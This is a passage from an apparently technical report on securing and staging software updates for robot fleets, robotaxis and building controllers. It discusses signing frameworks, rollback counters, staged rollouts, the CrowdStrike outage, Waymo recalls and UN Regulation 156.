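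Certification by version also fails if the maker is dishonest, since the maker supplies both the model and the reference values that attestation uses. The authority would have to do its own testing and calculate reference values from the copy it tested. It would also need to know where the robots are before it could choose 299 at random. Liu proposes standardised reporting of where companies deploy autonomous systems and what tasks they take over. He wants it mainly to track the effects on work, but with serial numbers added, the same reports would give inspectors a list to sample from.

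## Securing the update channel

An operator who finds a flaw in 10,000 robots can repair them all overnight with an over-the-air update. Anyone else who can make the robots accept an update can change them just as fast. The robots download the file, install it with full permissions and keep it after a restart, so an intruder needs no physical access. In *How one breached AI robot can disrupt an entire fleet*, Md Nur quotes Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET, who worries more about update mechanisms, management platforms and stolen credentials than about attacks on single machines. He says attackers tend to take the most efficient and scalable path. ESET sells protection against such attacks, but his view is supported by the GL.iNet break-in, in which malware reached customers' routers through the maker's own remote management service.

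A robot that can't receive updates keeps every flaw it was sold with. The maker therefore has to keep the update channel open for itself and closed to everyone else, including people who have broken into part of the maker's systems.

### From build server to running robot

Suppose a robot maker has trained a better grasping model and wants to release it as version 9, replacing version 8. Each step of a careful process prevents a different failure.

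| Step | What happens | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Build | A locked-down server assembles the release from reviewed code and an approved model file | A developer's laptop adds untested or infected files |
| Sign | The maker signs the hash of the release | Robots accept software from a stranger |
| Publish | The maker posts the release with a signed list of versions, hashes and suitable hardware | A robot installs software meant for another model |
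| Download | The robot fetches the file, up to the listed size | An endless file fills the robot's storage |
| Verify | The robot checks signatures, hash, version and hardware type | A damaged, altered or outdated file gets through |
| Install | The robot writes version 9 to a spare partition while version 8 keeps running | A power cut leaves the robot with half a system |
| Restart | The robot stops somewhere safe and starts version 9 | Software changes in the middle of a movement |
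| Self-check | The robot tests its cameras, joints, brakes and network | A robot goes back to work with software that starts but doesn't function |
| Confirm or return | The robot marks version 9 as good or restarts into version 8 | A bad update puts the robot out of service |

The maker uses a secret signing key to mark each update as genuine, and the key never leaves the maker. The robot holds only a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. An intruder who takes a robot apart therefore won't find a key that can forge updates, whereas Unitree's robots all held the same secret.

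A signature proves who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the file may still be harmful. In 2020 investigators found that intruders had slipped malicious code into the build process of SolarWinds, a US maker of network-management software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the infected update, which carried the company's genuine signature. A maker can guard against this by building each release on two separate servers and comparing the hashes. This works for ordinary code but is hardly practical for an AI model, because training is expensive and rarely produces the same file twice. The maker can only check that it ships the model its testers approved, so a backdoor the testers missed would pass all nine steps.

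Phones already use the spare partition. Android's *A/B (seamless) system updates* describes two sets of partitions, called slots. The running system uses one and leaves the other untouched as a fallback. According to *Update architecture*, documentation from Peridio, a company that sells update software, a device that loses power during the download discards the partial file, and one that loses power during installation detects the incomplete copy at the next start. The working system survives in both cases, but the second slot takes up storage. Android's *Frequently asked questions* puts the overhead on a phone at 320 MiB, about 2 per cent of a 16 GiB device but almost 10 per cent of a 4 GiB one. A robot with a 6-gigabyte model would need another 6 gigabytes for the second copy.

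The new software may crash and be unable to restore the previous version, so a small start-up program has to count failed starts and switch back to the slot holding that version, say after three failures. This program can't detect a robot that starts normally but then grips boxes too hard. A short test routine, such as moving the arm along a known path and looking at a marker on the charging dock, catches gross errors. Rarer errors appear only during normal work, so operators also limit how fast an update spreads.

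### Splitting the signing power

If one key signs every update, anyone who steals it can control the fleet. The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification that divides the power to sign among several roles, each with its own keys. Work on it began in 2009 and drew on earlier research that had found security flaws in all the popular Linux update systems. Uptane is the version of TUF for vehicles, and its *Best practices* suggests how many keys to use for each role on the server that stores the software.

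| Role | What its signature vouches for | Signatures needed | Where the keys are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys each role may use | 5 of 8 | Offline |
| Targets | Which files are genuine, with their sizes and hashes | 3 of 4 | Offline |
| Snapshot | Which lists of files belong together | 1 of 2 | Usually online |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the latest | 1 of 2 | Usually online |

An online key is stored on a server that signs automatically, while an offline key is kept out of the server's reach, for instance on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. The Update Framework (TUF) doesn't allow online keys for any role that devices ultimately trust for the files they install. A thief who steals only the timestamp key can delay news of an update but can't forge an update. According to TUF's *Roles and metadata*, the timestamp and snapshot roles have separate keys so that a maker that wants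 more protection can keep the snapshot keys offline too.

Suppose a maker has three targets keys, A, B and C, held by three employees, and its robots require signatures from any two. A thief copies key A from a laptop and signs a malicious version 10. The robots discard the file because it has only one valid signature. Signing twice with A doesn't help, because TUF counts each key once. The maker can still release genuine updates with B and C. The holders of the root keys then sign a new root file that replaces A with a new key, D. If the thief later steals B, robots with the new root file recognise only one of his two keys.

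A robot that was switched off when the root file changed still trusts A until it downloads the new file. An intruder who controls the download server could withhold that file, but only until the old one expires. Uptane suggests that root files last about a year, so a thief with both A and B could have months to attack the robots that missed the change.

The gain from a threshold is easy to calculate. If each key has a 1 per cent chance of theft per year (an invented figure) and thefts are independent, the yearly chance that a thief can sign updates is:

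One key: 1 per cent

Any one of three keys: 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3 per cent

Any two of three keys: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 per cent

All three keys: 0.01³ = 0.0001 per cent

Requiring all three keys protects best against theft, but losing a single key would then block every repair. Requiring only two tolerates one theft or one loss. This result assumes that the thefts are independent. If the employees keep their keys on the same server and 5 per cent of thefts take all three at once, these thefts add 0.05 × 1 per cent = 0.05 per cent to the risk, which is more than the whole risk from separate thefts. Uptane therefore advises keeping the keys apart from one another.

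Each signed list also has an expiry date. Without one, an intruder between the robot and the server could keep sending last month's list, whose signatures are still valid, and the robot would never detect that a repair exists. This is a freeze attack in TUF's terminology. If the timestamp list expires after a day, the robot detects the attack within a day, provided its clock is right. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the constant re-signing this requires by far the most controversial part of the framework, because it addresses a narrow threat. The threat is more serious for robots, since withholding a repair can leave open a known way to seize a moving machine. The expiry check is useless on a robot that an intruder already controls, so the backend should also watch for machines that stop reporting new versions.

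Under TUF, the operator decides what a machine does when a list expires. Raising an alarm is better than stopping work. If every robot stopped, a two-day failure of the signing server would halt the fleet, so the protection would itself introduce a common-cause failure.

### A second server for vehicles

A car contains dozens of small computers, and choosing the software for each one has to be automated, so the keys that sign those choices must be kept online. Uptane makes the risk of online keys acceptable by using two servers. People manage the Image repository, which holds the software and signatures made with offline keys. The Director, an automated server with an inventory of every vehicle, selects what each car should install. The car's main computer accepts a file only if both servers list it with the same size and hash.

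An intruder who seizes the Director can therefore choose only among genuine releases, but might still send old versions or combine versions that don't work together. To limit these risks, Uptane recommends that both lists also name the hardware each file fits and include a counter for detecting old versions. The smallest computers may check only the Director's signature and rely on the main computer for the other checks. The standard covers road vehicles but lists connected devices and drones as possible extensions. A robot has a similar layout, with a main computer and small controllers in its joints.

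Uptane also lets a fleet owner, such as a rental company, run the Director itself. An update can then be installed only if the maker has signed it and the owner has ordered it. Ruter would get similar control from its planned delay on incoming signals. An owner that runs the Director has to defend that server, since an intruder there could order mismatched versions for the whole fleet.

Using two servers doesn't protect against a corrupt build process, a problem Uptane leaves to other tools. It also doesn't make it easy to recover from the theft of important keys. If a maker loses control of its root or targets keys, Uptane recommends updating every vehicle by hand, because without trusted hardware such as a TPM it is hard to be sure that a remote repair has worked. If attackers have stolen enough root keys to meet the threshold, TUF considers it safest to assume they have already put malware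 on the machines, and calls safe recovery "nearly impossible".

### Going back without reopening an old flaw

Rollback means returning a machine to an earlier software version. If version 9 makes robots drop boxes, the operator wants version 8 back within minutes. An attacker who knows of a security flaw in version 8 also wants it reinstalled, and its signature is still valid. Android's *Use Verified Boot* describes this attack on a phone. An intruder whose control of the device would last only until a restart installs an older, more vulnerable version. The intruder then uses its flaws to gain permanent control and can disable updates.

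The remedy is a security counter, separate from the version number, that the maker raises only when a release closes a flaw too serious to bring back. The robot keeps the highest accepted value in tamper-evident storage and rejects any release with a lower one:

accept only if c_release ≥ c_stored

Here is an invented history:

| Version | Change | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | First release | 3 |
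| 8 | Faster grasping | 3 |
| 9 | Repairs a serious Bluetooth flaw | 4 |
| 10 | New model, which turns out to drop boxes | 4 |

A robot on version 10 can return to 9, which grips properly and has the repair, but not to 7 or 8. If the maker had put the new model and the Bluetooth repair into one release, the robots would have no good version to return to, and they would drop boxes or stand still while engineers built a new one. Makers should therefore release serious security repairs on their own whenever they can. The counter should also cover AI models, since an old model with a known backdoor is as dangerous as old Bluetooth code.

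Uptane by default rejects any release with a lower counter than the installed one. A maker could still allow rollbacks by never raising the counter, but Uptane advises against this because an intruder who controlled the Director, the automated server, could then restore any old version. If the maker must return to an older release, it can give that release a higher counter in a new targets list, which requires the offline keys. This is slower, but an intruder who controls only the Director can't do it.

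The robot should also raise its stored counters only after the new system passes its self-check. In an example from Android, the old slot carries the counters 42 and 101 and the new slot 43 and 103. If the device stored the new values earlier and the new system failed to start, the device would reject the old system too and have nothing left to run. During the trial, before the counters go up, an attacker can still bring back the old version. A longer trial gives the operator more time to notice dropped boxes but leaves the old flaw exploitable for longer, so a release that repairs a flaw already under attack should have a short trial.

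Makers don't always use the protection they have. *Verified boot*, documentation from Copperhead, which develops a secure version of Android, reports that device vendors are reluctant to raise the counter in early start-up software, possibly because they want to test past releases. Robot buyers can ask when the maker last raised its counter and which flaw prompted it.

### How Agility Robotics manages its machines

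In *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*, Bogle and Corpuz (2026) describe how their employer, the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, uses two platforms to run the robots it supplies as a service to warehouses and factories. One platform, Arc, assigns work. The other manages devices, including their identities, connections and software delivery. With this separation, a company can let a warehouse supervisor assign tasks without also letting them change the robots' software.

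The device platform delivers software, settings, AI models, calibrations and credentials through one system. This matters because genuine components may still be incompatible with each other. For example, if a new model expects camera positions in a different format, a robot with the old calibration might reach three centimetres to the left of every box. Settings need the same protection as code, as the French refrigerator attack showed.

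Update delivery is "declarative", meaning that engineers describe the state a robot should be in, and software keeps comparing the robot with that description and correcting any differences. A robot that loses its Wi-Fi during an update catches up when it reconnects. But anyone who can edit the description can change every connected robot, so edits to it need approval. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, documentation for the update service Foundries.io, describes one way to do this. Production releases have a different signature threshold from test builds, and an administrator signs them with an offline key. Someone with access only to the build server should then be unable to send updates to customers' machines.

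Each device has a unique, short-lived identity that Agility can revoke. If an identity lasted an hour, a thief who copied it could use it for at most an hour, unless he could also renew it. A short life would not have prevented the Shark flaw, though, because an owner's vacuum would have kept renewing a certificate with excessive permissions. The permissions attached to an identity therefore need a separate check.

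Connections start from the robot, so the warehouse's firewall can refuse all incoming connections, and a scan of the internet finds no open ports. This offers no protection if someone takes over the backend, because commands can travel back along the same link once the robot has connected. Staff get access only when they need it and only for their role, through logged connections. In emergencies, "break glass" access lets them in when the normal route fails. This access has to be powerful to be useful, so an operator should treat each use as an incident and check afterwards what the person did.

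Bogle and Corpuz list safety systems and chargers among the devices they manage, but their slides don't describe how they update the safety systems. If the same account could change a robot's planner and its safety controller, an intruder could disable both, so the safety controller should have its own signing keys or accept changes only by cable. The slides list requirements and tools, without measurements of how well the platform meets the requirements, but they show that a working robot company considers these controls practical.

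### Updates only by cable

Vermeer and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which robots would take updates only while at rest and wired to an authorised charging station. They expect this to give robots regular and urgent updates, keep updates from interrupting robots at work, and leave hijackers less chance to inject malware.

The first benefit depends on how the robot charges. A warehouse robot that docks every day would get an urgent fix within a day, but one that swaps batteries or sits in a storeroom might wait for months. Updating by cable is also no faster than updating over the air, since an over-the-air update can reach a working robot at once and install when the robot is next idle.

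The rule about rest is sound, but it doesn't require a cable. Uptane already advises installing updates only under safe conditions, such as when a vehicle is parked. A cable can, however, enforce the rule in hardware. If the circuit that allows writing to the robot's software storage closes only at the dock, an intruder who breaks in by radio can't make a lasting change, and a restart restores the genuine software. RAND's paper doesn't go into this detail, but the rule is much weaker without it, because an intruder who controls the main computer could ignore a ban that exists only in software.

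Updating by cable blocks an attacker with a radio nearby, but it doesn't protect against a stolen signing key or a hijacked backend if the stations themselves take updates from the network. Those are the routes to "millions of robots", the danger that most concerns Vermeer and colleagues. Updating by cable also wouldn't have closed the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots, which was in the Wi-Fi setup. A separate proposal in the same paper, to ban wireless reception except from authorised controllers, would have addressed that flaw. The paper still calls for a secure radio link so that people can direct robots away from danger.

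The comparison below uses invented numbers. It assumes 10,000 robots at 50 sites, a 6-gigabyte release, and data at $0.05 per gigabyte. It also assumes 2,500 charging stations that each cost $200 extra, and five technicians who each visit one site a day for $600.

| Method | Time to reach the fleet | Cost | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the air | About 1 day | $3,000 per update | Signing keys, backend, radio links |
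| Cable, networked stations | About 1 day | $500,000 once, then $3,000 per update | Signing keys, backend, stations |
| Cable, stations loaded by hand | About 10 working days | $500,000 once, then $30,000 per update | Signing keys, technicians' drives, stations |

Only update stations loaded by hand are cut off from the backend, but they are slower and give less protection against old versions. Toradex, which makes embedded computers, says in its guide *Offline Signing Keys* that customers may want long expiry times for offline updates, compared with perhaps 30 days for over-the-air updates. An outdated release on a forgotten drive would then pass the expiry check for longer.

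For most commercial fleets, signed over-the-air updates that install only when a robot is at rest are the better choice, because updating a fleet by cable could leave a known flaw open for ten days. Cable updates make more sense for safety controllers, which seldom change, and for robots at sensitive sites that return to the same docks every night.

### Controllers that need a visit

Many building controllers can only take new firmware from a technician with a laptop. Uptane forbids over-the-air updates to comparable vehicle computers if they can't verify updates at all. By that standard, an old controller without signature checks should stay on manual updates, even if they are inconvenient.

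Sending technicians to update controllers is slow and expensive. In a made-up example, suppose an owner has 400 buildings with 20 such controllers each, and a technician needs 20 minutes per controller, or nearly seven hours per building. Five technicians would take 80 working days, and at $600 per building the update would cost $240,000. If attackers are already using the flaw, the owner can't wait four months. Staff should first disconnect the controllers from the internet, as British retailers did with their refrigeration controllers, and technicians can update them afterward.

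A manual update needs no permanent remote connection, but if the technician takes the same laptop to every building, any malware on it can spread between them. The laptop should hold as little as possible beyond what the update needs, and the technician should compare the firmware's hash with one the maker supplies through a separate channel. Uptane suggests that carmakers check suppliers' software similarly, for instance by having the supplier read out the hashes on a video call.

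Small controllers often lack room for a second copy of their firmware, so an update overwrites the only one. If the update fails, the ventilation can stop until a technician restores it. The technician should therefore save the old firmware and settings before updating, carry a replacement controller, and avoid updating on the coldest day of the year. If the technician swaps a controller, the update server may flag the new one's unfamiliar key as an intrusion. Uptane recommends that authorised mechanics report such replacements through a separate channel.

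An owner can shorten the wait by installing a gateway in each building. The gateway downloads an update, verifies its signatures, keeps a copy of the old firmware and sends the new firmware to the old controllers over the building's wiring, if they accept firmware that way. At $1,000 each, gateways for 400 buildings would cost $400,000, less than two rounds of visits, and could deliver an update in a night or two. But they give intruders a remote path to equipment that had none. The owner can reduce this risk by opening the path only for the update and blocking anything else on the network from sending firmware to the controllers.

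These measures don't protect setpoints, such as the target temperature for a floor. An AI optimiser may change setpoints every few minutes, which is too often for someone to fetch a signing key from a safe deposit box each time. The owner can instead require signatures for the limits, such as 20 to 26 °C, and let the optimiser choose any value between them.

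## Rolling out an update in stages

Signatures keep forged updates out of a fleet, but a genuine update can still contain a mistake. If 10,000 robots install it on the same night, they all get the mistake. In a staged rollout, the operator sends an update to a small share of the fleet first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose a maker has a new release for a warehouse robot. Engineers first load it onto a test bench, which holds the robot's computers, sensors and a few motors without the rest of the body, and check that the parts start and communicate. They then run the release through thousands of simulated tasks, including every failure they have recorded. Next, the maker's own robots use it for ordinary work for a week or so, with staff nearby. The release goes to customers' robots only after these checks, starting with a first stage of perhaps 1 per cent of the fleet.

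The operator then holds the release while the fleet backend compares the updated robots with the others. If no trouble appears, the release goes to 10 per cent of the robots, then half, then all of them, with another hold after each step.

The robots in the first stage have to be representative of the fleet. If a hardware variant makes up 1 per cent of the robots, a random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of including none (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so the operator should deliberately pick some of each variant. Spreading the 100 robots over several sites also prevents a bad release from closing a whole warehouse.

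### Stopping a rollout automatically

An update may start causing problems while the operator's staff are asleep, so the backend should stop sending it as soon as certain measures cross a limit. The limits below are invented examples for a first stage of 100 robots with a two-day hold.

| Measure on the updated robots | Halt the rollout if |
|---|---|
| Failed self-checks | 2 robots fail and return to the old version |
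| Silence | 2 robots stop reporting for 10 minutes |
| Collisions | 1 robot hits a person |
| Safety-controller stops | 10 stops occur in two days |
| Human takeovers | The rate is 50 per cent above that of robots on the old version |
| Dropped or damaged goods | The rate is 50 per cent above that of robots on the old version |

The table includes robots that send no report because a robot that has crashed can't report the crash. A backend that counts only error messages could record no failures for a release that crashed many robots.

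Setting a limit means balancing false alarms against missed faults. Suppose the safety controllers normally stop 2 robots in 100 per day, so the operator expects about four stops during the hold. If stops occur independently, a sound release reaches the limit of ten less than 1 per cent of the time. A release that triples the stop rate reaches it about 76 per cent of the time, but one that doubles the rate reaches it only about 28 per cent of the time. A lower limit would catch more bad releases but also interrupt more good ones. The operator should compare updated and older robots at the same sites and over the same hours, since a busy day before a holiday can raise the number of stops in both groups.

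### What a small first stage can reveal

The sampling arithmetic for audits also applies to a first stage. If a fault shows in 1 machine of 1,000 during the hold, the chance that at least one updated machine reveals it is:

100 machines: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10 per cent

1,000 machines: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

3,000 machines: 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

A first stage of 100 machines is therefore likely to catch a release that breaks most machines but likely to miss one that breaks only a few. This may be acceptable if the machines only drop boxes, since the same fault would affect only about ten in the whole fleet over two days, but it matters a great deal if they injure people.

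If the release repairs a security flaw, machines still waiting for it remain vulnerable. The table shows a staged rollout to a fleet of 10,000 machines, with the update reaching 1, 10, 50 and 100 per cent of them at two-day intervals. Each updated machine is assumed to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing the fault in each interval.

| Days | Updated | Still waiting | Unpatched machine-days | Chance that the fault has appeared |
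|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 100 | 9,900 | 19,800 | 10 per cent |
| 3–4 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 18,000 | 67 per cent |
| 5–6 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 99.8 per cent |
| Total | | | 47,800 | |

Machines wait an average of almost five days for repair. By the time the operator is almost certain to have seen the fault, half the fleet has the new release.

Some faults take longer to appear than any of these holds last. In December 2015 Nest, which makes home thermostats, sent out an update with a fault that took about two weeks to show. In January the fault drained the batteries of some thermostats and left homes without heating. A two-day hold would have been too short to reveal it, however many thermostats were in the first stage.

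### When an urgent repair should go faster

Let a be the daily chance that an attacker reaches any given unpatched machine, E the number of unpatched machine-days, and Lₐ the loss from each machine attacked. Let q be the chance that the update contains a serious fault that the stages would catch, S the number of machines they would spare, and L_f the loss from each machine that the fault disables. On average, skipping the stages pays if:

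a × E × Lₐ > q × S × L_f

Suppose 1 update in 100 has such a fault, the first stage would catch it and spare the other 9,900 machines, a disabled machine costs $500 and an attacked one $2,000 (all invented). The stages are then too slow if:

a > (0.01 × 9,900 × 500) / (47,800 × 2,000) ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 1,900 per day

In a fleet of 10,000, the threshold is about five attacked machines a day. If a single attack would take over every unpatched machine at once, the same threshold means one such attack in about five years. An operator who knows that attackers are already using the flaw elsewhere should usually assume a higher risk than that.

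The operator doesn't have to choose between six days and none, however. Suppose 1 per cent of the fleet gets the repair for two hours, 10 per cent for another four hours, and then everyone. The exposure falls to:

9,900 × 2/24 + 9,000 × 4/24 = 2,325 machine-days

This is about 5 per cent of the original exposure, and the short holds still reveal a release that crashes machines within minutes. Dropping these holds would save money only if attackers were reaching more than about 1 in 94 unpatched machines per day. An urgent repair should therefore normally keep its stages and shorten the holds. The formula includes only financial costs. If either the flaw or a bad repair could injure someone, the operator should take the machines off the dangerous work, then repair them at a safer pace.

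### CrowdStrike's missing stage

On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike released a routine update without a first stage. The update contained new settings for the Windows version of Falcon, its software that watches computers for signs of intruders. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the settings at 04:09 UTC to gather data on possible new attack techniques. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems began to crash and restart in a loop.

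According to SecurityWeek, CrowdStrike found that the program that checked the settings before release expected a different set of inputs from the program that read them on customers' computers. The second program therefore tried to read memory beyond the data it had, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had no test for this mismatch.

According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the company already released its main software in stages, starting with its own systems, after several kinds of automatic test. But it sent out the settings files separately and more often, and relied on the checking program for these. If it had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the computers and waited an hour, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million.

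CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the affected computers were already crashing at every start before they could fetch the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of the Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

According to The Stack, CrowdStrike now sends new settings to a small test group, then to successively wider groups, and returns to the old settings if problems appear. Customers also have more control over when they receive new settings. A robot operator who stages firmware but sends speed limits, maps or AI models straight to every machine has the same gap that CrowdStrike had before these changes.

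### Why a new AI model is harder to release

A bug fix usually changes a few lines of code, and engineers can list most of the functions that depend on those lines. Training a model further can change millions or billions of parameters, so its behaviour may shift in situations nobody anticipated. If those situations are rare, they may not occur during the first stage of the rollout.

A Waymo robotaxi update failed in this way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, traces the fault to the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while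 children might still be crossing. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, several weeks after it came out, and the first known incident occurred on 22 September. Whatever limited use came before had not revealed the fault. The citations that police and schools issued show why. Waymo knew of 12 between 25 September and 14 November, a period of 51 days, and the recall covered 3,067 cars:

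3,067 cars × 51 days / 12 citations ≈ 13,000 car-days per citation

A first stage of 31 cars on the road for two days would have had about a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a citation. The whole fleet would have had to drive for about 13 days to reach a 95 per cent chance. The true fault rate was higher than the citation rate, since many incidents lead to no citation. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents, according to an email from Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation. But even if the fault rate were five times the citation rate, the first stage would have had about a 98 per cent chance of missing the fault.

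Calendar days are therefore a poor measure of a hold for this kind of software. The operator can instead end the hold once the updated cars have encountered each important situation a set number of times. If they have encountered 3,000 stopped school buses without passing one, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that they pass fewer than 1 in 1,000. Staging those encounters on a test track takes effort, but the operator doesn't have to wait for them to happen by chance.

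### Running the new model silently

Robots and cars can go through a limited version of the silent trial that suits building optimisers. The old model drives the machine while the new model receives the same camera images and instructions. The software records the new model's commands without carrying them out, and engineers then look at the moments when the two models disagreed.

This allows the whole fleet to take part at once, since the silent model's mistakes have no physical effect. Over two weeks, 3,067 cars would have accumulated about 43,000 car-days, with a more than 95 per cent chance of meeting a situation like those that led to citations. The record would then have shown the old software staying behind the school bus while the new software proposed to drive on.

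Engineers still have to find the harmful disagreements between the old and new models. Suppose 10,000 robots each make 1,000 comparable decisions a day, and the models disagree on 0.6 per cent of them (invented numbers). That gives 60,000 disagreements a day, far too many to review individually. Many are harmless, such as going round a pallet on the left instead of the right. If the models choose partly at random, two copies of the old model may already disagree on 0.4 per cent of decisions, so only about 20,000 of the disagreements come from the new training. Engineers can sort the disagreements by possible harm and look first at those in which the new model would have moved faster, come closer to a person or continued after the old model had stopped.

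The comparison is limited because the machine always follows the old model. If the new model would have turned left at the first shelf, the operator can't learn what it would have done at the second, because the robot never went there. Small errors that would add up over a minute of movement can stay hidden for the same reason. Agreement between the models is also weak evidence of safety, since both may make the same mistake. If a robot lacks the memory to run two large models together, the operator can record the sensor data and run the new model on it later in a data centre. Silent running works best as a filter before the first stage, which remains the only test of how people and objects react to the new model's movements.

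### Robotaxi recalls

In the United States, a vehicle recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and the remedy may be a software update that the owner never notices. Waymo owns all the cars it recalls, so it can change their software without asking anyone. Its recalls since 2025 are some of the best public records of how updates reach a working robot fleet.

The oldest filing here is Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers flooded roads, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of cars in the two latest recalls, which appears to be the entire fleet.

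| Filed | Fault | Cars | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | Could hit gates and chains across the road | 1,212 | New release from 7 November 2024 |
| 10 December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Update, 5–17 November 2025 |
| 6 May 2026 | Slowed for flooded lanes without stopping | 3,791 | Limits on driving, 20 April 2026; full repair still in development |
| 2 July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Freeway limits, then update, 16–29 June 2026 |
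| 19 November 2026 | Moved off after losing sight of an officer's signal | 4,488 | Update, mid-September to 6 November 2026 |
| 19 November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway driving suspended; no repair yet |

In most of these cases, the cars received the repair before the recall became public. The updates also took longer than sending them over the network required. Waymo calls its school-bus repair a "hotfix" outside the normal schedule, but released it incrementally over 12 days.

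The flooding case shows how an operator can act at once without skipping the stages. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that an empty car drove into a flooded stretch of road on 20 April. On the same day, Waymo further restricted the weather in which its cars may drive and changed their maps. NHTSA lists these changes as an interim remedy. Such a restriction is easier to check than a new driving model, because a car that stays off a road can't make a mistake on it.

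However, restrictions have to be broad enough, and Waymo's record on freeways suggests that this is hard to judge. After six cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, the company limited freeway driving until it had improved how the cars became aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June and began to return to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last car received the update. Eight more incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers. Waymo then narrowed where its cars could drive, but Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three more cars drove through coned-off sections three days later. California barred the company from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide. The company says that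 none of the incidents in the November recall caused a collision or an injury.

The hand-signal recall followed a collision. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash to 8 May, so the rollout ended about six months after the crash.

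An update can also reach every car and still leave the problem unsolved. NHTSA began an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the school-bus repair had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

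At least one of the later incidents had a cause outside the driving software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigators, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, to check whether there was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Testing the new software alone could not have found this error, so a rollout's measures should also cover the people who help the machines.

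### UN Regulation 156

US law lets makers certify their own vehicles, so Waymo needs no federal approval before it sends an update. Many other countries test a vehicle type before it goes on sale, a process called type approval, but a later update can make the test results unreliable. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156*, in force since 22 January 2021, addresses this problem.

Under the regulation, a maker must first show an authority that it has sound procedures for managing updates. *UN Regulation No. 156*, in Glama's copy of the text, limits the resulting certificate to three years and lets the authority check the maker at any time. The authority also tests a vehicle of each type to see whether the maker has done what it documented. The rules count a change of settings as an update, and itemis, which sells engineering software, notes that they cover updates made by cable in a workshop as well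 as over the air.

For each update, the maker must assess whether the existing approval still holds. It has to consider whether:

- entries in the documents behind the approval need changing;
- the earlier test results no longer cover the vehicle;
- a change to the vehicle's functions affects its approval.

A repair to a car's music player would not normally affect the car's approval. But an update that changes how automatic steering keeps the car in its lane may make the earlier steering tests irrelevant. The maker then has to ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one before installing the update. Makers give the approved software in each regulated system an identification number, the RXSWIN. An inspector who reads the number from a car can tell which approved configuration the car should have.

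The maker must also record the purpose of each update, the systems it may affect and confirmation that it passed its tests. Drivers must be able to learn what an update changes and how long it takes. If installing it while the car is being driven could be unsafe, the maker must ensure that nobody can drive the car during installation. These rules do not require the maker to release an update in stages.

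The assessment suits ordinary software better than a retrained driving model. Retraining might change any of the model's behaviour on the road, so a strict reading of the condition about test results would send almost every new model back for approval. A looser reading lets the maker decide that the old results still apply if the new model passes the same tests. Waymo's August 2025 release could well have passed a fixed set of driving tests that did not include a stopped school bus.

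Governments are still revising the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* lists a new series of amendments on the UN forum's agenda for 10–14 November 2025, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* records that they were adopted by 42 votes to none. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a later document on how to interpret the amendments, makers updating vehicles already on the road need an identification number for every approval they assess, unless they plan no updates for the system concerned.

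Robots and buildings have no close equivalent. The regulation covers agricultural tractors, so a driverless tractor may fall under it, but a warehouse robot does not. The EU's Machinery Regulation does not require a new assessment for a planned update. Inspectors typically check a building's construction and fire systems at handover, and the owner's engineers test the controls. An optimiser added five years later seldom needs approval from anyone but the owner.

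Buyers can fill part of this gap by contract. They can require the maker to state the purpose of each release, which functions it may change, which earlier safety tests the maker has repeated, and why the others still apply. The last explanation is the most useful because it obliges the maker to say in writing that a new model has not invalidated the tests the buyer relied on.

### Updating buildings that people are using

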